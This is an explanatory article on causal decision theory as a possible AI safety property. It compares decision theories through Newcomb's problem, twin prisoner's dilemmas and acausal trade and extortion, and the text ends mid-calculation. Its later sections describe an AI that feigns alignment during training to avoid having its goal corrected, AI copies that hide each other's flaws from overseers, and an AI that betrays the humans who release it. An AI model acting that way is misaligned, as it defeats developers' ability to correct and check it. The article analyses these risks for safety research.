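# Causal decision theory as a safety property for AI systems

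## How causal decision theory differs from its rivals

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the outcomes they would cause, holding fixed everything the actions do not affect. Some AI safety researchers have considered building AI systems that use CDT, because such systems would ignore deals, threats and tacit cooperation that depend only on a correlation between their own choice and that of an agent they cannot affect.

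Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. The puzzle long seemed to have little practical relevance, since people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or anyone who can reliably predict their choices. But *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems may often face such situations, because other agents can copy or inspect their source code or weights.

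### Two ways to compute an expected value

The competing theories agree that an agent should maximise expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by the outcome's probability, then adds up the results. The theories disagree about which probability to use.

The probability of an outcome has to depend on the action somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing.

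Evidential decision theory (EDT) brings in the action by ordinary conditional probability. It ranks actions by how good the agent should expect the world to be, given that it takes the action:

EDT: value of a = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

CDT keeps the sum and changes the probability:

CDT: value of a = Σ P(outcome | do(a)) × U(outcome)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, in which an equation for each variable describes how its causes set its value. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explains an intervention as surgery on these equations. The surgery deletes the equation that normally sets the action, substitutes the chosen action wherever the action appears in the other equations, and changes nothing else. This can change the probabilities of things causally downstream of the action, but not of things upstream.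 Conditioning on the action keeps every equation, so it also allows inferences from the action back to its probable causes.

A pair of formulas in Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, narrows the difference to a single term. Suppose a hidden state s influences both what the agent does and what happens to it. Then:

P(outcome | a) = Σ P(outcome | s, a) × P(s | a)

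P(outcome | do(a)) = Σ P(outcome | s, a) × P(s)

Both sums run over the possible hidden states. An evidential reasoner treats its own action as evidence about the hidden state, while a causal reasoner does not. If the action provides no such evidence, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two rules agree.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different actions in a case that the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, uses to introduce CDT. A parasite makes its human hosts fonder of cats. Among people offered a kitten to pet, 20% of those who pet it have the parasite, compared with 10% of those who don't. The kitten is not infected. An evidential reasoner who badly wants not to have the parasite leaves the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection. A causal reasoner pets it, because doing so cannot change whether they already have the parasite.

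Most people who consider the case agree with the causal reasoner, and cases like this one are a major reason CDT has its following. Defenders of EDT reply that the agent would first notice its own urge, and once it has taken the urge into account, acting on it supplies no further evidence. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sets it out for a parallel example about smoking.

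### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chose, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent knows all of this.

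For a causal reasoner, the contents of the opaque box lie outside the reach of the choice. Let q be its probability that the million is there. The intervention leaves q alone, so the two values are:

One box: 1,000,000q

Both boxes: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever q may be. The accuracy p appears in neither line, so CDT takes both boxes at every p. (The calculation assumes that the agent is sure it stands before the real boxes, and is not a simulation that the predictor is running to make its forecast.)

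An evidential reasoner lets its choice inform it about the contents. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability p. Given two-boxing, it is there only if the predictor erred, with probability 1 − p:

One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher value when 1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which simplifies to p > 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These figures assume the standard form of EDT. Some of its defenders extend the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem and argue that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires well enough would learn nothing more about the prediction from its choice. If so, an agent following EDT would two-box as well.

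The threshold is so close to one half because the prizes are so unequal. It equals one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one, so when one prize is much larger than the other, the two theories disagree even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, builds on this to argue that someone could stage a genuine Newcomb problem today, with a predictor that exploits statistical patterns among the participants. Everitt and colleagues find the same structure in ordinary life, for instance when an employer predicts whether an employee will prove trustworthy. They expect predictions of an AI to be even better when the predictor can read the AI's source code.

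A Newcomb-like problem is a decision in which something the agent cares about depends on a prediction or copy of its choice, not only on the choice's effects. After fifty-seven years of debate, by Neal's count, there is still no consensus on whether two-boxing is a mistake.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A copy can take the predictor's place. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the game happens once, against a copy of oneself, with no communication. The agent's payoffs might be these:

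| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player here faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's act in the role of the prediction. The calculation has the same form. If a causal reasoner assigns probability q to its twin cooperating, then cooperating is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the value of q. The twin reasons identically, so both defect and get 0.

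An evidential reasoner facing an exact copy of itself expects both to make the same choice. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, so it cooperates.

EDT can also recommend cooperating with a less exact twin, but this requires a higher probability of a match than in Newcomb's problem. Let m be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's own. Cooperating is then worth 2m − 1 and defecting 2(1 − m), so EDT cooperates only when m exceeds 0.75. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Schwarz's chapter, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. With an 80% chance of a match, staying silent means an expected 2.4 years and confessing means 4, so an evidential reasoner stays silent. A causal reasoner confesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes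 cooperation with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Two newer theories side with EDT on both problems, for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed the first of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Its formula looks like CDT's with the intervention moved to another place:

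FDT: value of a = Σ P(outcome | do(my decision procedure outputs a)) × U(outcome)

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, yet both must give the same answer to the same sum. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the copy runs the same procedure as the agent, so FDT compares a world where both cooperate (worth 1) with a world where both defect (worth 0), and it cooperates. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has an accurate model of the procedure, so supposing that the procedure outputs "one box" makes the million likely, and FDT one-boxes above the same threshold as EDT. The two theories differ in the kitten case. The parasite neither runs the agent's decision procedure nor predicts it, so an FDT agent treats the infection as beyond its control and pets the kitten. FDT belongs to a wider family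 called "logical decision theory".

FDT requires an agent to suppose that its decision procedure returned a different output, but a given procedure with given inputs can return only one, so the agent must suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares take as given a graph of what would change along with the output, and they acknowledge that deriving such a graph from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so a reasoner who took the supposition at face value could conclude whatever it liked. This is less of a problem for CDT. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could in principle measure CDT's probabilities with a randomised trial that assigns actions to similar agents, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignment.

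Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. UDT follows the policy that looked best before any observations were made, where a policy is a complete plan pairing each possible observation with an action:

UDT: choose the policy π with the highest Σ P(outcome | π) × U(outcome), using the probabilities from before any observation

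Dai illustrated the idea with a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, agents following CDT or EDT keep their money, since paying now gains them nothing. An agent following UDT pays, because it evaluates the policy of paying from before the toss, when its expected value was ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950 if the predictor never errs.

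Dai's first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) scored each action separately, and an agent using it could fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent picks $10 or $20 after a coin toss and receives the money only if a simulation of it that saw the opposite result picks the same amount. The first version may settle on $10, while the revised version, which selects a whole policy at once, always gets $20. UDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is accurate enough, and it cooperates with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

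FDT and UDT combine two ideas that can come apart, and MacDermott and colleagues separate them. One is updatelessness, the practice of judging policies without regard to what the agent has since observed. The other is a logical notion of dependence, on which a copy's choice counts as a consequence of one's own. The separation shows up in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the choices are as follows:

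| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| UDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |

The last row describes an agent that picks its policy in advance but counts only the policy's physical effects. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because its policy affects the predictor's forecast, but it defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma because its policy has no effect on the twin's. Updatelessness alone therefore does not make a causal reasoner cooperate with its copies.

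### Variants of causal decision theory

CDT is a family of theories. They all aim to count only what an action would bring about, but they differ on how to define the causal probabilities in the formula. Pearl's do-operator is one fairly late definition. In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a conditional, "if the agent did a, then s would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. This definition has a problem when outcomes depend on chance. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be false that it would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails, so the probabilities of the two conditionals do not add up to one.

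Brian Skyrms avoided conditionals by dividing the world into factors the agent may influence and factors outside its influence. He calculated an action's expected utility under each complete description of the factors outside the agent's influence, then averaged the results, weighting each by the agent's unconditional probability for that description. The earlier formula with P(s) expresses this in Pearl's notation. Lewis instead averaged over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on its present actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions recommend the same actions in cases that meet their shared background assumptions, including Newcomb's problem, and philosophers have looked for special cases where the recommendations differ.

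The choice of definition matters for anyone who wants CDT as a safeguard, because what CDT recommends depends heavily on how "would" is interpreted. Schwarz observes that if the right answer to "what would happen if I took one box?" were "I would find a million", then FDT would be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper conceived it, rather than a rival. He thinks that answer strains ordinary English, but a designer who specified only that an AI should weigh what would happen if it acted would not have ruled it out. The protective effect depends on a definition that holds the prediction and the twin's choice fixed while the agent compares its options.

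### Cooperation, trade and extortion without contact

Correlation-based cooperation means cooperating because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality in 1983. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes Hofstadter's players as aware enough of their shared rationality to take the similarity of their reasoning into account. In one of his games, twenty people who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and the prize is paid only if exactly one of them asks. Players who expect the others to reason as they do should each ask with probability one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. The approach is most straightforward among identical agents. Agents who differ may disagree about how to split the gains, and *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that a simple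 decision then becomes a negotiation.

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot affect each other, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts the other will do the same. The partners need not be alike or share any goals. According to LessWrong's entry on acausal trade, neither needs to know that the other exists, so long as each gives some probability to a suitable partner and can predict its behaviour well. If one agent values time above all, another values space, and each is in a universe rich in what the other wants, each could devote some of its surroundings to the other's goal, expecting the other to do the same. Reputation, retaliation and outside enforcement play no part. *“Fully” acausal trade* uses "fully" only for trade between partners whose futures never interact, since two agents in neighbouring rooms may later meet and have ordinary causal reasons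 to keep a bargain.

Acausal extortion is a threat that works only because the victim reasons about what a distant or future agent would do in response to the victim's predicted choice. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, presents it as the counterpart of acausal trade, with a penalty in place of a favour. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. The LessWrong writer Raemon discusses it in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) and is confident that such threats do not work on humans. Ordinary blackmail, by contrast, can give a causal reasoner good reason to pay, because paying may cause the blackmailer to keep a damaging secret.

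## Why a causal reasoner ignores deals and threats from distant agents

In an acausal trade, an agent accepts a loss because it expects a distant agent to do something valuable in return. An agent using CDT counts the loss but not the expected return when deciding whether to trade.

Suppose an AI is choosing between actions while a distant agent decides whether to do it a favour. Let d stand for the distant agent's choice. Nothing the AI does reaches the distant agent, so intervening on the AI's action leaves the probability of each d unchanged:

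P(d | do(a)) = P(d)

If the total value is whatever the AI's action achieves locally plus whatever the distant agent contributes, then:

CDT: value of a = local value of a + Σ P(d) × U(d)

The last term is the same for every action, so although it may be very large, it cancels when the AI subtracts one action's value from another's. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) describes the same step in AI systems that only make predictions. The causal version of such a system considers the causal consequences of its predictions and treats everything else as fixed. An evidential reasoner would use P(d | a) in the last term, and this probability can differ between actions.

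The term cancels exactly only if the two contributions simply add up. If an AI wants a hundred paperclips and no more, its estimate of how many exist elsewhere affects whether it should make another. But it still treats the distant agent's choice as it would treat the weather, as something to plan around and not something its decision can alter. (An opponent that commits itself first can exploit this planning, and an AI that suspects it is a simulation may not regard the other agent as out of reach.)

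### Paperclips and staples

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a simple example in *Acausal trade barriers*. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples, at 1 unit of utility per item. The two have no causal connection. They are identical apart from their locations and goals, and both know all of this. Each can cooperate, which makes 10 of the item the other values, or defect, which makes 1 of the item it values itself. Clippy's payoffs are:

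| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy defects | 11 | 1 |

Let q be Clippy's probability that Stapley cooperates. If Clippy follows CDT, cooperating is worth 10q and defecting is worth 10q + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is. Stapley reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 10 if both had cooperated.

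If Clippy follows EDT, cooperating is worth 10 × P(Stapley cooperates | Clippy cooperates), and defecting is worth 10 × P(Stapley cooperates | Clippy defects) + 1. Clippy therefore cooperates when

P(Stapley cooperates | Clippy cooperates) − P(Stapley cooperates | Clippy defects) > 0.1

Armstrong's agents use a theory on which identical agents must choose alike, so the gap is 1 and they cooperate. A much weaker link would be enough for cooperation. If Stapley's chance of cooperating is 55% given that Clippy cooperates and 40% given that Clippy defects, cooperating is worth 5.5 to Clippy and defecting is worth 5. Clippy's choice depends only on the gap between these chances, not on how likely Stapley is to cooperate overall. With chances of 95% and 90%, Clippy defects, because defecting is worth 10 and cooperating is worth 9.5.

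Suppose the giver of a favour loses c and the receiver gains b, and both sides face the same terms. EDT cooperates when the other side's probability of cooperating is more than c/b higher given that it cooperates than given that it defects. A weaker correlation is therefore enough to persuade an evidential reasoner when b is larger relative to c, but a causal reasoner won't cooperate however large b is.

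### Threats

The same arithmetic applies to acausal extortion. Suppose a distant agent demands something that would reduce the AI's utility by c, and will inflict a loss L if it predicts that the AI will refuse. Let r be the probability of punishment, which CDT treats as the same whether the AI complies or refuses. Complying then has an expected utility of −c − rL and refusing has −rL, so refusing is better by c. An evidential reasoner complies if the probability of punishment given refusal exceeds the probability given compliance by more than c/L. If c is 1 and L is 1,000, a difference of just over 0.001 is enough. An extortionist can lower this threshold by threatening a larger loss, but a causal reasoner will still refuse.

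This protection covers only punishments that respond to a prediction. If a future AI instead punished people based on records of what they did, their choices would causally affect whether they were punished. A causal reasoner convinced that such an AI was coming would have the same reason to comply as any other blackmail victim. Roko's basilisk can take either form. CDT would help more if the future AI followed it too, since punishing people for past conduct cannot change that conduct.

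FDT also tends to resist threats, but for a different reason. Nate Soares, who proposed the theory with Yudkowsky, argues that an agent known to give in will attract more threats, so an FDT agent refuses. He allows that it could give in if no other agent it might plausibly meet would exploit this. Its refusal therefore depends on a judgement about which other agents exist, whereas a causal reasoner can dismiss an acausal threat without that judgement. FDT does better against ordinary blackmail, because a causal reasoner often gives in.

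### Cooperation across a very large universe

Clippy has one trading partner, but Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that real agents may have an enormous number. He starts from a game adapted from Hofstadter, in which twenty people who cannot communicate each receive a letter asking them to choose C or D. Answering C adds $2 to every other participant's payoff, and answering D adds $5 to the participant's own. According to the letter, the organiser chose these people because they think alike about problems of this sort.

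If all twenty answer C, each gets $38, and if all answer D, each gets $5. A lone defector would get $43. For a causal reasoner who expects k of the others to cooperate, C is worth 2k dollars and D is worth 2k + 5, so D is better by $5. For an evidential reasoner, C is better if choosing it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. With nineteen others, each one's probability of cooperating would have to be a little over 13 percentage points higher given C than given D. With a thousand others, a difference of just over a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

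Oesterheld then extends the game to distant agents. Several theories in physics imply a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do. Some of them have different goals from ours and care about what happens far away, including here. Sometimes an agent can advance a stranger's goals a great deal while setting back its own only slightly. If its decision to help is evidence that similar agents will also help, it faces the same kind of choice as a recipient of Hofstadter's letter.

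In his example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. It can gain 1 unit for its own goal, or 100 units for distant agents who value things such as art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things but also of misery, which it could easily relieve. If the two choices mirror each other, the suffering-reducer should help under the c/b rule once its own choice shifts the other's probability of helping by more than one percentage point, whereas a causal reasoner takes the 1 unit.

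Oesterheld argues that the agent should also help cooperators who can do nothing for it, because its choice may correlate with the choices of others who can help it but whom it cannot help. To get the full gains from the scheme, he concludes, every participant should pursue the same goal, a weighted sum of what all the participants want.

### Why designers might want an AI that refuses

An AI's principals are the people or organisations it is meant to act for. If Clippy's principals want paperclips and Clippy makes acausal deals, they will find it making staples. Clippy might explain, perhaps correctly, that a distant agent is making paperclips in return. But if the two agents' futures never interact, the case that *"Fully" acausal trade* singles out, neither Clippy nor its principals will ever see those paperclips. The principals could not tell whether Clippy was trading well, had misjudged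 its partners, or wanted staples for their own sake.

Oesterheld's version covers more than a single trade. An AI that accepted his conclusion would in effect replace its principals' goal with an average of strangers' goals. Principals who found his argument convincing might welcome this, because they would expect their own goals to do better overall. Other principals would lose control of their AI's goal. A causal reasoner would not change its goal because of this argument.

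Cutting off an AI's communication would not prevent these deals and threats. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* suggests that a superintelligence could infer the existence of others from the fact that greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Since no message has to arrive, designers have no channel to block and would have to change how the AI reasons or what it wants.

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) raises a more immediate worry, which involves an agent's earlier and later selves. The paper aims to prevent deception by building myopic AI, which pursues only its present task and gives up nothing now for later gain. Deception of this kind requires such a sacrifice, because the AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards. In the paper's test case, a button gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it.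 But the agent may reason that its predecessor thought as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks better, even though the agent cares only about the current episode. A causal reasoner takes its predecessor's choice as given, so it presses the button.

The post sets out five requirements for a decision rule that would resist such reasoning. The agent should defect against its own copies, try to cheat on acausal deals, never doubt which situation it is in, refuse counterfactual muggings, and never become or build an agent that breaks these rules. CDT meets the requirements on copies, deals and muggings. It may or may not meet the one on doubt, and it fails the one on self-modification.

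Soares thinks some people misunderstand FDT and its relatives when they hope that AI capable of acausal deals would be good for humanity. They hope that even an AI with alien goals might strike a bargain that left humans a share of the universe. But an FDT agent cooperates only when cooperation gets it more of what it wants. For example, if someone fills Newcomb's opaque box without predicting anything, an FDT agent takes both boxes, since the contents no longer depend on its choice.

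Humans deciding whether to release an AI would resemble someone who fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem without regard to what the player will choose. Suppose they offer to release a paperclip-making AI in exchange for half the universe. The offer gives the AI a reason to keep its promise only if they would have kept it locked up had it been going to cheat. If they barely understand its mind, they might put the chance that it keeps its promise at 50% and accept an expected quarter of the universe. They would then release an AI that was going to cheat just as readily, and by cheating it would get twice as many paperclips. A superintelligence elsewhere might be able to read the AI's intentions even if its makers could not, so the AI could keep a deal with the superintelligence and betray the humans. Soares suspects that people who understood a mind well enough to verify such a deal could build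 an AI that wanted good things without one.

He does allow that an AI might store scans of human brains to sell to aliens it later meets. This is ordinary trade, so a causal reasoner could do the same.

Soares's argument removes one reason to prefer an AI that makes acausal deals, but he does not propose CDT as the remedy. Hardly anyone defends the whole case for CDT as a safeguard against such deals. Armstrong wanted to block acausal trade because some of his ideas for controlling AI rely on AIs being at odds with each other. *Acausal trade barriers* does this by changing the agents' goals without changing their decision theory. Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, has argued that an aligned AI should be a causal decision theorist because it would perform as well as any rival once it had replaced itself with a better program where needed. He was not trying to protect it from distant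 bargainers. Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of CDT, has said that a causal reasoner might be adequate for a first advanced AI with a limited task, provided it thought only about nearby things, was not generally superintelligent and could not freely modify itself.

AI systems are also unlikely to have this property by default, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples reported in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*.

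### Value beyond causal reach

If the universe is as large as Oesterheld supposes, most of what anyone could value in it lies beyond any causal influence from Earth, and a causal reasoner does not try to improve that part. A commenter raised this objection to Cohen's proposal. The commenter argued that some predicaments end and an AI can prepare for others, but that every agent starts out in a prisoner's dilemma with the rest of the multiverse, which neither a CDT agent nor its successors would ever leave. The commenter thought the loss could be catastrophic.

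Cohen replied that nothing humans do improves regions they cannot affect. He argued that choosing which decision procedure to run is an ordinary physical act with physical effects, but that no act can change what a given algorithm outputs, because that is a mathematical fact. His first priority was to avoid destroying the real world, and he thought even 0.1% of AI safety resources would be too much to devote to the question of those regions.

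The commenter pointed out that, by that reasoning, Cohen should defect against his own twin. Cohen agreed that he would, but added, "I would rather be someone who didn't." The commenter did not think cooperating required anyone to change mathematics, and compared the objection to the reasoning of a man who decides the future is already fixed and then walks off a cliff. The commenter argued that CDT's "what if" questions are about fictions too, because only one action ever takes place. Cohen thought those questions were much less fictional, because a different action would change the world but not mathematics.

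What the AI loses by ignoring distant agents depends on the dispute over Newcomb's problem. If CDT is correct, it loses nothing, and if not, the loss may be immense. In "The Evidentialist's Wager", William MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone who is unsure should lean heavily towards the evidential answer. Suppose a designer is 95% confident in CDT and 5% in EDT. A sacrifice loses 1 unit locally, but if EDT is right, 1,000 units of benefit elsewhere also count in its favour. Its expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 − 1 = 49, so the AI should make the sacrifice.

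The wager assumes that one can compare amounts of value across rival decision theories. It also becomes less persuasive as confidence in CDT rises, because it then relies on a huge amount of value to make up for a tiny probability that CDT is wrong. Defenders of large-universe cooperation accept this second criticism when confidence in CDT is extreme, but deny that anyone should be that confident.

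A designer could accept the wager and still want a causal reasoner for now. If the AI stays under human control, people can decide later whether to cooperate with distant civilisations. But waiting may reduce what they can gain. An agent's choice is evidence about what others do only while the agent is uncertain about it, a point Oesterheld summarises as "Lack of knowledge is evidential power". As the agent learns more about the others, P(d | a) moves towards P(d), and EDT's reason to cooperate weakens.

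The objection takes another form if humans lose control. *AI character is a big deal* (2026), an essay on which dispositions AI companies should cultivate, lists acausal cooperation among the things that might make a world better even after AI has taken over. An AI with alien goals that cooperated with distant civilisations would partly serve their values, some of which might resemble ours. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, once guessed that working out what such cooperation recommends and building an AI to match might be 20% as good as building an aligned AI, but he later said this figure was too low.

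A misaligned causal reasoner would ignore such deals, so friendly civilisations elsewhere could not persuade it to allow some flourishing. Soares doubts that this loses much, since civilisations that want to trade for flourishing would have to offer the least where aligned AI is already in charge. He thinks they would have little reason to offer a paperclip-maker enough to give up paperclips in a universe it already controls.

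### Norms instead of trades

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems that bear on whether acausal trade is feasible, thinks most discussion of the subject focuses on the wrong thing. He argues that two civilisations would need far fewer resources to reason about each other than to reach a deal in the way usually described, by running simulations of each other that contain further simulations. He also argues that bargaining with one partner is a poor use of effort when a civilisation could do something that a great many partners would value at once. He expects the result to look more like a society with shared norms than a set of private contracts.

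To show that such reasoning need not go round in circles, he uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose the parties' dispositions guarantee that □(□x → x) → x. In words, they keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would be borne out. Then x follows:

1. x → (□x → x) is true by logic alone.
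2. So □x → □(□x → x), because anything provable from x is provable if x is.
3. Combining line 2 with the parties' dispositions gives □x → x.
4. Line 3 now has a proof, so □(□x → x).
5. Combining line 4 with the parties' dispositions gives x.

No agent has to simulate another. A causal reasoner could follow the proof, but under CDT it would have no reason to adopt the disposition towards agents it cannot affect.

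How much a causal reasoner would miss by ignoring distant agents depends on which norms distant civilisations share. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's territory and not planting false beliefs in a mind that has opened itself to persuasion. Humans already hold norms like these and could try to give them to an AI directly, whatever its decision theory. If Critch is right, an aligned AI would lose less by ignoring distant agents than talk of forgone trades suggests. He does not expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms unprompted, and he says the norms will not solve AI safety.

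Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their goals into one. Critch answered that merging goals already requires agreement on how to combine them and on how to deal with a party that has exaggerated its preferences to get more. Dai also suggested that much of the acausal economy might consist of unaligned AIs that other civilisations created by accident, because he considers the risk from AI very high for humanity and sees no reason to think humanity unusual. An AI that joined this economy would then use part of its principals' resources to further the goals of those unaligned AIs.

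## Cooperation between copies of the same AI

The more practical argument for CDT is about copies of the same AI, which already exist, whereas nobody knows whether distant civilisations do. A company that deploys a language model runs many instances of it at once, all with the same weights. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that copies of the same agent may also act for different people.

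Some safety methods use one AI to check another. People cannot read everything an AI produces, so a developer may ask a second AI to criticise the first one's plans, or have two AIs argue against each other. The second AI may well be another instance of the same model, and the method fails if that instance hides the first one's faults instead of exposing them.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave this as a reason for testing language models on Newcomb's problem. They suggested that an agent using EDT might avoid pointing out flaws in a plan that a separate instance of itself had written. The models they tested tended to take one box, as both EDT and FDT recommend.

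A small example shows how such silence could arise. Suppose two copies each write a flawed plan, and each then checks the other's. A copy gains 1 point for reporting a flaw and loses 5 if the other copy reports the flaw in its own plan. They decide at the same moment and cannot communicate. If q is a causal reasoner's probability that the other copy reports, its options are worth:

Report: 1 − 5q

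Stay silent: −5q

Reporting is worth 1 more whatever q is, so a causal reasoner reports. An evidential reasoner expects an exact copy to act as it does, so it compares −4 for reporting with 0 for silence and stays silent. It also stays silent with an inexact copy if the copy's probability of reporting is more than 20 percentage points higher given that the reasoner reports than given that the reasoner stays silent.

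### The button and deception in training

An agent can be in the same situation with its own earlier versions. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode (one run of the task) and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses under CDT, but under EDT it refrains if it expects its predecessor to have made the same choice. A partial match is again enough. The EDT agent refrains if the probability that its predecessor pressed is more than 10 percentage points higher given that the agent presses than given that it refrains. By refraining, it gives up a reward now and leaves its successor better off.

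An AI that deceives its developers during training makes a similar sacrifice. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but it has come to want corner B. It will run five times, and the developers will correct it only after the first or second run. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its goal and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B in the remaining three runs. So the robot pretends to share the developers' goal until training ends.

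Nothing in the robot's calculation depends on correlation. Its good behaviour causes the developers to leave its goal alone, and a causal reasoner can see that as well as anyone. CDT by itself therefore does not prevent this kind of deception. The robot pretends because its goal extends over later runs, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* lists such a goal among the necessary conditions for deception of this kind. Myopia is meant to remove that condition. The button example shows why myopia might need CDT's help:

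| | Cares about later episodes | Cares only about this episode |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | refrains | presses |
| EDT, with closely matching predecessors | refrains | refrains |

Only the agent that presses would also decline to sacrifice present reward by deceiving its developers.

In real training, it is less clear what a myopic agent would gain from its predecessors' restraint. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that the obvious gain is existence. If an earlier version had failed to deceive, training might have changed it so much that the present agent would never have existed. Another possible gain is deployment, which is improbable for any one version but might be very valuable to it. A causal reasoner would regard both as settled, since its predecessors have already acted.

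A myopic agent that uses CDT can still be deceptive if its myopic goal happens to favour deception. For example, an agent whose only goal in this episode is to leave the button alone will do so. More realistically, an agent might aim to do well by the standards of the training process, and so perform well in training while being unsafe. In their post, Xu and Hubinger consider this unlikely to matter in practice, because such a goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and they do not expect training to reach it by steps that each improve performance.

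### Cooperation through repetition and agreements

CDT rules out cooperation based only on the correlation between copies' choices. Copies that meet repeatedly still have a causal reason to cooperate, because what one does now affects what the other does later.

Take the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for a lone defector. Now let the twins play it indefinitely, with each round counting for γ times as much as the one before. Suppose the other player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. The choices are worth:

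Keep cooperating: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Defect now: 2

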